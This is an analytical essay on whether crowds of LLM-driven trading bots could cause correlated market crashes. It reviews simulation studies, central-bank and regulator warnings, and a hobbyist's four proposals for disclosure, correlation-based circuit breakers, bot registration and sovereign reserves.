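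The 2007 losses are the better precedent for Eythorsson's argument, since the funds had not coordinated and lost money because they traded alike. But they had billions of dollars and had borrowed heavily. In 2010, one badly designed selling rule set off the fall, and the high-speed firms that made it worse were professionals. Prices also recovered quickly both times, whereas a government funding crisis requires them to stay low.

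### One fake headline and 400 agents

Wang and Saxena simulated a crash using decisions they had measured in three LLMs: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each simulated agent managed 300 shares of one company, with a true value of $100 a share, and made a decision every 240 seconds. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole position, so the agents did too. Other traders bought whenever the price fell below $100, but only at a limited rate, as in a thinly traded stock.

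In one test, the agents read a false, unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company. Without agents, the report lowered the price by 0.1%. With 400 agents, it caused a crash, meaning a fall of at least 5%, in every run with every model. The price fell by about 9.6% on average. In the run that Wang and Saxena trace in detail, it recovered within minutes. With 100 DeepSeek agents, the price crashed in only 2% of runs.

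Much of this is due to how fast the agents sold. The 400 agents together held 120,000 shares. When an ordinary selling program sold the same number over ten minutes, the price fell by only 2.6%. The agents sold theirs within about four minutes, faster than the other traders could buy.

In another test, a large outside seller caused a 9.2% crash, similar in size to the one in 2010. Adding 400 DeepSeek agents deepened it to 17.3%, because that model tended to sell in a falling market once its position was losing money. Gemini agents deepened the crash only to 10.8%, and Luna agents had no effect because Luna did not trade on price changes alone.

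Two controls outside the LLM removed the crashes that the agents had caused or deepened. An automatic halt froze an agent's new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall. Hard limits capped each position and stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% of a full position. With both in place, the fake headline lowered the price by 1.1% and the outside crash stayed at 9.2%. A simulated version of the pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks never started in 300 headline runs, because the price fell too gradually to trigger it.

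The results depend on how closely the agents act together. When each agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, the headline caused a crash in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, but in 97% of runs with 600. A crash also took more agents in a deeper market, about 1,500 when the market was five times as deep. Mixing the three models made no difference to the headline result with 400 agents.

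The models reacted differently to some real hoaxes. Wang and Saxena replayed the 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account, which had briefly sent US shares down. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in more than 95% of decisions, while Luna nearly always held its shares, usually on the grounds that the report needed confirmation. The tweet crashed the market in every run with 300 DeepSeek or Gemini agents and had no effect on a market of Luna agents. So the choice of model can matter a great deal, even if LLMs often make the same mistakes.

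### Selling rules in AI wealth advice

Kohli simulated a much larger group of investors, clients who have AI agents manage their savings. The agents hold cash and shares in 20 large US companies. In the main version, they manage 5% of the market, and about 80% of clients use the same AI provider, which matches the leading chatbot's share of use in September 2026. The agents' views on which shares will do well are correlated across providers, at a level based partly on measurements by Ross and colleagues.

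Separate automatic rules limit each client's risk. Half the agents reduce their holdings when volatility rises, and 30% halve their holdings when the client's account has fallen by more than 15%. Kohli found that in the worst 1% of five-day periods, the agents' own trading pushed the market down by at least 1.4% when they managed 5% of the market, and by at least 2.2% when they managed 15%. The paper's term for this measure is tail liquidation.

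Spreading the clients evenly over ten providers changed this figure by 0.2%, which is indistinguishable from zero. The change was small because shared views mostly move money between shares. If every agent prefers company A to company B, they all sell B and buy A. This crowds trades into individual securities but takes little money out of the market as a whole. The risk rules, by contrast, make many agents cut their overall shareholdings at about the same time.

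Changing those rules worked much better. Kohli gave agents different thresholds for selling, spread their trades over five days, and capped their combined share of trading when it grew too large. Together these changes cut tail liquidation by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients. Different thresholds alone cut it by 52%.

The same kind of rule contributed to the stock market crash of October 1987. Investors had $60 billion to $90 billion in "portfolio insurance", which used formulas to sell as prices fell. US share prices took about two years to return to their earlier peak, so a crash worsened by automatic selling doesn't always reverse within days.

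Having more providers did help when a false signal reached only one of them. The market fell by about 1.05% if that provider had 80% of clients, but by 0.19% if it was one of ten equal providers. When the signal reached all providers, the market fell by 1.2% to 1.3% however the clients were divided. A misleading news story that every bot reads is more like this last case.

### How well the simulations fit his scenario

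Shared models did not drive the market-wide falls in Kohli's simulation, but this need not contradict Eythorsson, because a crisis in one country is not a market-wide fall. To an investor who can buy any country's bonds, Turkey's are a single security, and bots that sold them to buy Mexico's would be crowding in the way Kohli describes. The simulation therefore gives some support to the idea that shared models could lead bots to single out one country.

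It gives less support to the idea that using more models would prevent this. Ten equal providers reduced the agents' effect on relative share prices by at most 5%, while the changes to the selling rules reduced it by 24%.

The model also differs from his scenario in basic ways. It contains no bonds, credit default swaps or currencies, and its agents follow fixed rules rather than running on LLMs. It leaves out traders who might deliberately buy what the agents are selling. Kohli replayed the months of the 2011 euro crisis with agents managing 10% of the market, and the agents deepened an 18.8% fall by 1.8 percentage points. The replay used US share prices, so it can't show what agents would have done to Italian or Greek bonds. Five percent of the US stock market is worth trillions of dollars, many thousands of times the $100 million in the lira example.

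Wang and Saxena's agents are closer to hobbyists' bots, since each handles one retail account of about $30,000. But the agents all start with the same stock, while hobbyists' bots are spread across thousands of contracts, so many would have nothing to sell when a particular headline appeared.

If many bots do hold the same position, a crash is more likely in a thin prediction market than in the bond market. Suppose the bids for the Calgary rain contract add up to $2,000, and 50 bots each try to sell $100 worth after a false forecast of a dry June. They would use up all the bids, and the price could fall to a few cents until someone noticed the mistake. The losses would be limited to people who traded that contract, because they have no loans that could force them to sell anything else.

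### From prediction markets to larger ones

Eythorsson calls prediction markets "the proving ground, not the endgame", and some individuals already use bots to trade shares. In its first week, Jake Nesler's bot, which Bloomberg described in May, held off buying Nvidia shares after a jump in their price, avoiding an estimated loss of $10,000. By September 2026 the US broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts that AI agents trade for their owners, according to Wang and Saxena. In the deeper of Wang and Saxena's simulated markets, 1,500 agents caused a crash. That is about 1% of the number of Robinhood accounts, though the agents would all have to hold the same share and run on the same model. In a March survey of 938 US investors cited by Kohli, 62% used AI tools for investment decisions, but many of them may only have asked a chatbot for advice.

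Professional traders expect slower change in their own work. In November, St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that they cited the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. They have an obvious interest in predicting slower change. Still, no figure comparable to Robinhood's has been found for individuals' bots in government bonds, so such bots are least visible in the part of the market that Eythorsson's scenario depends on.

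There is no known report of AI agents causing a crash in shares, bonds or currencies in 2026. Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) covers a November warning by Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) describes a bot that sent someone $250,000 instead of a small tip, but there is no sign that this moved a market.

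The closest thing to a real case so far is the March trial in which 45% of the active agents bought a small crypto token, FEET, within an hour, though a crash would require selling. LLMs could have caused a brief crash in an obscure share or contract without anyone recognising it, because public trading records don't show which orders came from an LLM.

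## What regulators can see, and his four proposals

Eythorsson writes that people like him are "invisible to every monitoring framework", because regulators watch banks while hobbyists report to nobody. This is only partly true, since exchanges and brokers know a good deal about each bot they deal with. But nobody counts the bots as a group or knows which LLMs they run on, and his proposals are meant to close that gap. However, he would ask AI companies about trades they rarely see, and exchanges about models they can't identify.

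### The warnings he cites

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for threats to the whole UK financial system. In its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee found little evidence that financial firms used advanced AI for core trading, investment or lending decisions. One reason was that firms considered such systems too hard to interpret and predict. The committee expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly, and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

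Eythorsson reports this accurately, and he is right about the committee's focus. It planned to monitor AI by repeating a survey, gathering market intelligence and talking to industry. These methods are aimed at regulated firms and would not reach an individual such as a hydrologist in Calgary.

The same record also gives a good reason to watch large firms first. After war broke out in the Middle East, hedge funds unwound positions that many of them shared and cut their net borrowing against UK government bonds by £19 billion, or 21%. Yields on two-year UK bonds rose by a percentage point, and the committee judged that the funds had amplified the rise. This resembles Eythorsson's scenario, with similar strategies and simultaneous selling in a government bond market, but the sellers were a few professional firms using borrowed money. The £19 billion reduction is more than 200 times what 10,000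 bots with $10,000 each could sell.

Eythorsson also quotes Jonathan Hall, a committee member, as warning of an emerging "monoculture". Hall's speech, *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), doesn't use that word, though it does argue that once traders agree on the best kind of model, nobody will have a financial reason to back a different one. The word may come from press coverage such as Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns*, which used it in describing a committee report.

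"Emerging" is also too strong. Hall presented the speech as a thought experiment about neural networks that firms might one day train to trade, and he thought new AI models could at first make markets more diverse. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank did not yet see a systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

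Hall's remedies were loss limits inside the trading program, a human overseer with a kill switch, and stress tests that show how the program reacts to hostile scenarios. Each needs a manager whom a regulator can hold responsible. A hobbyist does the jobs of manager, programmer and risk officer alone, and may be asleep when the bot goes wrong.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the financial authorities of the major economies. Eythorsson objects that the surveys and regulatory reporting it recommends work only where someone can count the participants. The board's October 2025 report also suggested indirect indicators, such as how concentrated the use of popular models is, according to the blogger elmerdata's summary in *AI Is Now a Financial Stability Problem*. A regulator could estimate that concentration without a list of users. The board conceded that monitoring was still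 at an early stage, which supports Eythorsson's general complaint.

He also cites a San Francisco Fed paper on "model monocultures" but gives no title, and no paper matching his description has turned up.

### What exchanges, brokers and the CFTC already see

Each bot on Kalshi uses the secret key of a customer whose identity Kalshi has checked, so the exchange can tell who owns the bot, what it bids and how quickly it withdraws its bids. The CFTC requires the exchanges it licenses to keep an audit trail of orders and trades, which CFTC staff can inspect.

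Polymarket's international exchange identifies traders by their wallets, which have no names attached. Investigators can sometimes trace a wallet's money to a cryptocurrency exchange that checked the owner's identity. Completed trades appear on a public ledger, but Polymarket matches orders on its own servers, so the public can't see bids that a bot placed and withdrew.

The CFTC does look for individuals. Ars Technica's *The US is betting on AI to catch insider trading* (2026) quotes its chairman, Michael Selig, as saying that the agency feeds trading data into AI tools to help it decide where to investigate and whom to subpoena. The agency is also pursuing people in the US who disguise their location to use Polymarket's international exchange. But these investigators are looking for fraud, manipulation and insider trading. A thousand traders whose bots all make the same honest mistake break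 no rule, so the agency has no reason to investigate them.

A US database called the consolidated audit trail tracks orders for shares and options across exchanges. It would be the obvious place to look for bots that trade alike. But Paul Atkins, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), is considering scrapping it in its present form and having the agency oversee trading directly, according to Law360's *SEC's Atkins Floats Takeover Of Key Market Surveillance Tool*.

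Some hobbyists' bots have also become much easier to count since 27 May 2026, when Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect their own AI agents to its stockbroking service. Each agent trades from a separately funded account, and the customer gets a notification for every trade and can disconnect the agent with a tap. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* gives instructions for connecting Claude Code, ChatGPT, Grok and several other services. The agent can read the details of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, but can place orders only in the one opened for it.

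Robinhood therefore knows exactly how many such accounts it has, and reported more than 150,000 by September. Some owners may still approve every order, since Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* describes trade approvals as on by default. Other brokers have similar products. Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* reports that Public began offering agents on 31 March and SoFi followed in late June.

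Having the data does not mean supervising the bots. Robinhood tells customers that its support staff can review what they asked an agent to do and what the agent did, but it states in the same announcement that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents.

The table shows who can see what. The entries for AI companies and those in the last column are inferences from how the connections work.

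| Observer | Bot's owner | Orders | LLM behind the orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Yes | Yes | No |
| Polymarket's international exchange | Wallet only | Yes | No |
| Public, from Polymarket's ledger | Wallet only | Completed trades | No |
| Robinhood, for agentic accounts | Yes | Yes | Probably the AI service, not always the model |
| Anthropic or OpenAI | Paying customer | Only if the LLM places them itself | Yes |

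No row has a plain "yes" in every column. Finding out whether bots on Claude were all selling the same share would require combining an AI company's records with a broker's, and there is no sign that anyone does this.

Eythorsson adds that hobbyists have "no capital requirements" and "no circuit breakers". Capital requirements exist so that traders can cover their losses, but buyers of event contracts have already paid the most they can lose. An exchange's circuit breaker, which pauses trading when a set limit is reached, stops hobbyists' orders too.

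### What has changed since April

Eythorsson called the committee's April assessment the sharpest from any major institution. The Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden gave a sharper one on 30 June, when she told a central banking conference in Portugal that agents which respond alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) adds that the Bank's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that people can't realistically check everything an agent does. A news report carried by Euronext describes this as a shift after years of officials insisting that existing frameworks were enough.

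The Bank is now running simulations with Germany's central bank and the BIS to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. It is also considering whether markets need a kill switch that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Such a switch would also apply to hobbyists' bots, although Breeden spoke mainly about firms, which so far use autonomous AI mostly for research and other low-risk work.

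On 23 June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats sent the SEC 13 questions about brokers that let customers' AI agents trade. Among other things, they asked whether the agency has studied herding among agents trained on similar data (question 11), whether it has required limits on orders and positions, when an agent or its developer must register as a broker or adviser, and whether Congress needs to change the law. They also urged the SEC to revisit its 2023 proposal, withdrawn in June 2025, on conflicts of interest in brokers' use of predictive software.

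They asked for answers by 31 July. The SEC had published none by August, according to elmerdata, who points out that such a letter is only a request. No later reply has turned up, nor has any new US rule written for AI trading agents. So Eythorsson's complaint about rules still holds in December, but his claim that nobody is looking at people like him is no longer true.

### Disclosure by AI companies

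Eythorsson's first proposal would require AI companies to monitor and disclose how much people use their models for autonomous trading. He argues that the companies "can see the API calls", the requests that a program sends to an LLM. That is true, but a request often doesn't show how the answer will be used.

When a bot uses the LLM only to estimate a probability and ordinary code to place the order, the AI company doesn't see the order, which goes straight from the owner's computer to the exchange. For the Calgary rain contract, the bot sends the company the contract's rules, some weather news and a question about June. A bot in a Metaculus tournament, which never trades, sends much the same text.

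Trading is easier to recognise when the LLM places the orders itself, as it can through Robinhood, because the orders pass through the AI company's systems. The company can also see that a user is building a trading program if the user asks for a connector to Kalshi during a coding session. But the company cannot tell from the session whether the user ever ran the finished program with real money.

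A company could have an LLM classify its customers' requests, as Anthropic did when Claude sorted 400,000 coding sessions by subject and outcome. Rare uses are hard to measure this way. Suppose one customer in 1,000 runs a trading bot, and the classifier catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million customers, it flags 900 who run bots and 9,990 who don't, so only about 8% of the flags are right.

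The company could still publish a fair total by correcting for the known error rates:

estimated share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

Here that gives (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or the correct 0.1%. But if the false-alarm rate is actually 1.1% and the company believes it is 1%, the estimate is 0.21%, more than twice the true figure. A published count would need regular checks against customers whose use the company knows for certain.

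AI companies already brief financial authorities. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2026) starts from a briefing that Anthropic gave the FSB in May 2026 on its Claude Mythos Preview model. The UK can also oversee technology suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, under its critical third parties regime. It had not used these powers by mid-April, when a minister said the first decisions on which firms to include should come during the year, according to *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (Bruce, 2026). The regime covers services to financial firms, so it would need widening before it could require a count of hobbyists.

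Open-weight models are a bigger problem for the proposal. Their developers publish them, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without sending the developer any requests to count. The 3,505 crypto accounts that often traded alike in early 2026 all used such a model, Qwen3-235B. Breeden, citing the UK's AI Security Institute, says the best open models are only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A bot owner who wanted to avoid disclosure would therefore lose little capability by switching, and one who wanted to cut costs might switch anyway. A company that rents out open models on its own computers could report on them, but a law that named only the developers would not cover it.

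Even a perfect count of customers would not show how much money their bots trade. Kohli tested which measures predict how far AI agents' selling would push down a simulated market in its worst weeks. One index used the agents' combined orders, public share prices and an estimate of how far orders move prices. It explained 56% of the variation in simulated economies held back for testing. The concentration of AI providers, the kind of figure disclosure would supply, explained none of it.

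Knowing each provider's share would still help regulators judge the damage if one provider were hacked or began giving faulty answers. For the more general danger of many agents selling together, brokers and exchanges have the useful data, since they already see their customers' orders. Asking them for totals would be easier than asking Anthropic to guess which questions about the weather come from traders.

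### Pauses triggered by correlated orders

His second proposal is a circuit breaker that detects when bots using the same models are moving together and pauses trading before the price moves. Existing circuit breakers mostly react to prices. For most of the day, the largest US shares have price limits 5% above and below their average price over the past five minutes. If the average is $50, the lower limit is $47.50. When the best asking price drops to that limit and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. A separate rule pauses the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, pauses it again at 13%, and closes it for the day at 20%. The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020.

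Eythorsson has a point that price limits can miss a rapid but smooth fall, because the limits are measured from a moving average. If a share falls steadily by 1% a minute, its five-minute average is only about 2.5% above the current price, so the share can lose 10% or more without touching the limit. This is why the pause never started when a fake headline crashed Wang and Saxena's simulated market.

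They also work poorly in prediction markets. When the airport's rain gauge passes 100 millimetres in mid-June, the "yes" contract should jump from 70 cents to nearly a dollar at once. A 5% limit would block the trades that correct the price. A breaker based on who is trading therefore has some appeal in these markets.

A circuit breaker that acts before prices fall also has a precedent. The five-second pause during the 2010 Flash Crash came from software that paused trading if a chain of waiting stop orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a set level, would push the price outside a permitted range. The exchange had those orders in its own system, but it doesn't have the name of the LLM behind an order.

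#### How an exchange could find out the model

The exchange could ask which LLM is behind each order. EU rules already require trading firms to identify the algorithm responsible for an order, and the US futures exchange CME requires each order to be marked to show whether a person or a program entered it. Adding a field for the LLM would cost little. The answers would be hard to check, because owners could leave the field blank, lie, or not know. A bot might use a cheap model for most decisions and a better one for the rest, or take the median output of several companies' models, as nostreambot does in forecasting tournaments.

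The exchange could also try to infer the model from a bot's behaviour. Suppose the forecasting errors of two bots have a correlation of 0.70 if they share a model and 0.40 if they don't, as in Begin and colleagues' experiments with small LLMs. By a standard approximation, the exchange would need forecasts from both bots on about 85 unrelated events to tell reliably whether they share a model. But it sees only trades, which reveal less than forecasts, and few pairs of bots will have traded 85 of the same contracts before one owner changes the model.

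#### Agreement is often correct

A simpler version checks only whether bots are all trading in the same direction, regardless of the model. Suppose 100 bots trade each of an exchange's 1,000 busy contracts in every five-minute period, and the exchange pauses a contract when at least 70 of the bots are on the same side. Even if the bots chose sides at random, this would cause about 23 pauses a day. Raising the threshold to 80 would remove nearly all of them.

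It would not remove the pauses caused by real news. When the rain gauge passes 100 millimetres, every competent bot should buy "yes". Ross and colleagues found that similar trading does harm only when the shared information is misleading. The orders alone don't show whether it is. This is the best argument against the proposal, and identifying the model wouldn't answer it, because bots using the same model can also all be right.

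Pauses can make selling worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. The rule took effect twice in four trading days, apparently in part because investors hurried to sell before the market shut. The authorities then suspended the rule. A correlation limit could cause a similar rush if bots could detect that it was close.

A pause also works only where trading goes through one place. If Kalshi stopped a contract, traders could trade a similar one on Polymarket. Adrian (2026) warned the European Central Bank's annual forum that circuit breakers and kill switches may be less effective in markets that are fragmented or where dealers trade directly with each other. Government bonds and currencies trade largely this way, so the proposal is weakest in the markets Eythorsson worries about most.

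#### A limit on the total

Kohli tested a cap on AI agents' combined trading that doesn't require access to the model or to any individual's orders. Brokers could work out the total without revealing their own figures.

Suppose the agents at three brokers are trading the same share. On balance, the first broker's agents want to sell $4 million, the second's want to sell $2 million and the third's want to buy $1 million, so net sales are $5 million. Each pair of brokers agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts. With secret numbers of 10, 7 and 3, the brokers might report 21, −5 and −11. No report reveals the broker's real figure, but the three still add up to 5. Adding a little random noise to the total then hides any single client's trades.

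This limit doesn't cover bots that trade from ordinary accounts without being disclosed to the broker. Like any such limit, it also slows trading after real news. It is still the most practical form of what Eythorsson wants, because brokers already have the necessary data.

### Registration of every bot

The third proposal is that regulators in the major financial centres register every autonomous trading system, regardless of size. Whether existing rules apply mostly depends on size, speed or profession.

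| Rules | What they require | Would they cover a bot like his? |
|---|---|---|
| India, in full force since April 2026 | Brokers register algorithms with the exchange; home-made ones only above 10 orders a second | Orders identifiable, registration unlikely |
| EU, MiFID II, since 2018 | Investment firms tell regulators that they use algorithms, test them and keep a kill switch | Usually no; the broker has duties instead |
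| US, Regulation AT, proposed 2015, dropped 2020 | Registration of automated traders with direct access to an exchange and high volume | Possibly, if it traded enough |
| Eythorsson's proposal | Registration of every bot | Yes |

India's rules are the closest match, since its securities regulator wrote them with retail traders in mind. A customer who connects a program to a broker needs a personal key and a fixed internet address that the broker has approved. Algorithmic orders carry an identifier from the exchange so that officials can trace them. Someone who writes a bot for personal use has to register it only if it sends more than 10 orders a second. A bot that waits for an LLM would rarely trade that fast, but the broker would still know that a program was placing the orders. These rules cover India's stock and derivatives exchanges, not foreign prediction markets.

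MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, regulates firms. A bank that trades by algorithm must notify its regulator, test its programs and be able to cancel all its orders at once. A private person who trades through a broker normally counts as a customer under the law and has none of these duties.

In the US, the CFTC proposed Regulation AT in 2015. A revised version the next year would have required only traders with direct access to an exchange who averaged at least 20,000 contracts a day to register. Trading firms objected most to letting officials inspect their source code without a subpoena. The CFTC withdrew the plan in 2020 and adopted general principles that make exchanges responsible for preventing disruption by electronic traders. Kalshi and Polymarket's US platform have to follow these principles because they are licensed exchanges.

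A limit of 20,000 contracts was high for futures, where a single contract can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. But at 41 cents each, 20,000 rain contracts cost $8,200. If Regulation AT had survived unchanged, it could have applied by accident to some very small bots on Kalshi, so a threshold for event contracts would have to be in dollars.

#### Does a $10,000 bot add as much risk as a $10 million one?

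Eythorsson wants no threshold because, he argues, a bot trading $10,000 contributes to correlation risk "the same way" as one trading $10 million. Under the square-root rule for price moves, a $10 million sale on its own moves the price about 32 times as far as a $10,000 sale (√1,000 ≈ 32).

The gap between large and small bots is wider when other bots are selling too. Suppose others are already selling $100 million of the same currency. A bot that sells another $10,000 multiplies the total price move by √1.0001, which increases it by 0.005%. A bot that sells another $10 million multiplies it by √1.1, which increases it by 4.9%. The large bot, with 1,000 times as much money, therefore adds nearly 1,000 times as much to the price move.

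His claim is wrong for a single bot, but he has a sound point about large crowds of bots, because each one could fall below any sensible threshold. US traders who buy or sell $20 million of shares in a day have to identify themselves to the SEC, and a crowd of hobbyists could together trade far more than that without any of them having to do so.

#### What registration would cost

The initial paperwork would be manageable. If officials spent ten minutes on each of Robinhood's 150,000 agentic accounts, that would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 people working for a year. Keeping the register up to date would be much harder. The blogger hoiboy-uk saved changes to one trading system 69 times a day, and an owner can replace a bot's LLM by editing one line. In India, sellers of algorithms whose workings customers can't see must register them again when they change the logic. If that rule applied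 to hobbyists, it would produce either a flood of forms or an outdated register.

People who hide would not register, and the CFTC is already pursuing US residents who disguise their location to use Polymarket. A country that stayed out of the scheme would also attract the bots that other countries had excluded, which is presumably why Eythorsson asks for coordination between countries.

Registration would also do little to stop a bot from malfunctioning. In August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital, which the SEC already regulated, lost about $460 million in 45 minutes after it installed new trading software incorrectly. An SEC rule in force since the previous year required brokers like Knight to check orders against preset limits before sending them. Knight's checks were inadequate, and the SEC fined the firm $12 million.

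India's approach of marking orders looks better than a register of owners. It puts the work on brokers, which already know their customers, and it shows how much automated accounts are buying and selling at a given moment, which is the figure that matters. It could also cover a $10,000 bot while requiring only a key from its owner. It would not cover the anonymous wallets on Polymarket's international exchange, but their trades are already public.

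### Reserves and contingency plans

Eythorsson's last proposal is for the governments of small open economies, such as Iceland, New Zealand and Singapore, to hold larger reserves, negotiate emergency credit in advance, and plan how to disconnect their government debt markets from automated trading during a cascade. None of these three countries appears in his crisis scenario. Singapore is an odd choice for larger reserves, because its official reserves are already worth more than half of its annual output.

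Reserves are foreign money that a central bank can use to buy its own currency when others are selling. By 2008, Iceland's banks had grown to about ten times the size of its economy, and its central bank did not have enough reserves to supply the foreign currency they owed. That October, the US Federal Reserve opened dollar credit lines for New Zealand and Singapore, but not for Iceland. Iceland restricted the movement of money out of the country and did not lift most of the restrictions until 2017. Its experience is a reason to arrange credit in advance, whether or not trading bots are involved.

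Holding more reserves than a country needs is also expensive. If a government borrows at 5% to hold reserves that earn 3%, an extra $5 billion costs it $100 million a year. In the earlier example, 10,000 hobbyists' bots could sell $100 million of lira in total. Paying that much every year to prepare for a sale of the same size would make no sense, so only the risk of selling by banks and funds, which can last for months, could justify larger reserves.

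Britain's experience suggests making the sellers safer instead. In autumn 2022, UK pension funds that had invested with borrowed money were forced to sell government bonds when prices fell, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England stopped the spiral by buying £19.3 billion of bonds with its own currency, so it needed no foreign reserves. Regulators then required such funds to hold enough cash and other liquid assets to withstand severe falls. According to the Bank of England, the funds remained resilient in March 2026, when yields jumped again.

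Disconnecting a bond market from automated trading would be the hardest part to carry out. A government can give orders to exchanges at home, but foreign dealers trade its bonds among themselves. Shutting out automated trading during a panic would also remove buyers along with sellers, because many of the programs post bids. In 2010, prices fell faster once firms running such programs withdrew.

A cash reserve is a cheaper precaution and fits his scenario better. A government that normally sells $2 billion of bonds a week and keeps $8 billion in cash can cancel its sales for four weeks to avoid borrowing at the higher yields. If the bots have misread an ambiguous budget, the pause gives the finance ministry time to explain it and other investors time to buy the bonds cheaply. If yields are still high after a month, investors other than the bots probably share the doubts about the budget.
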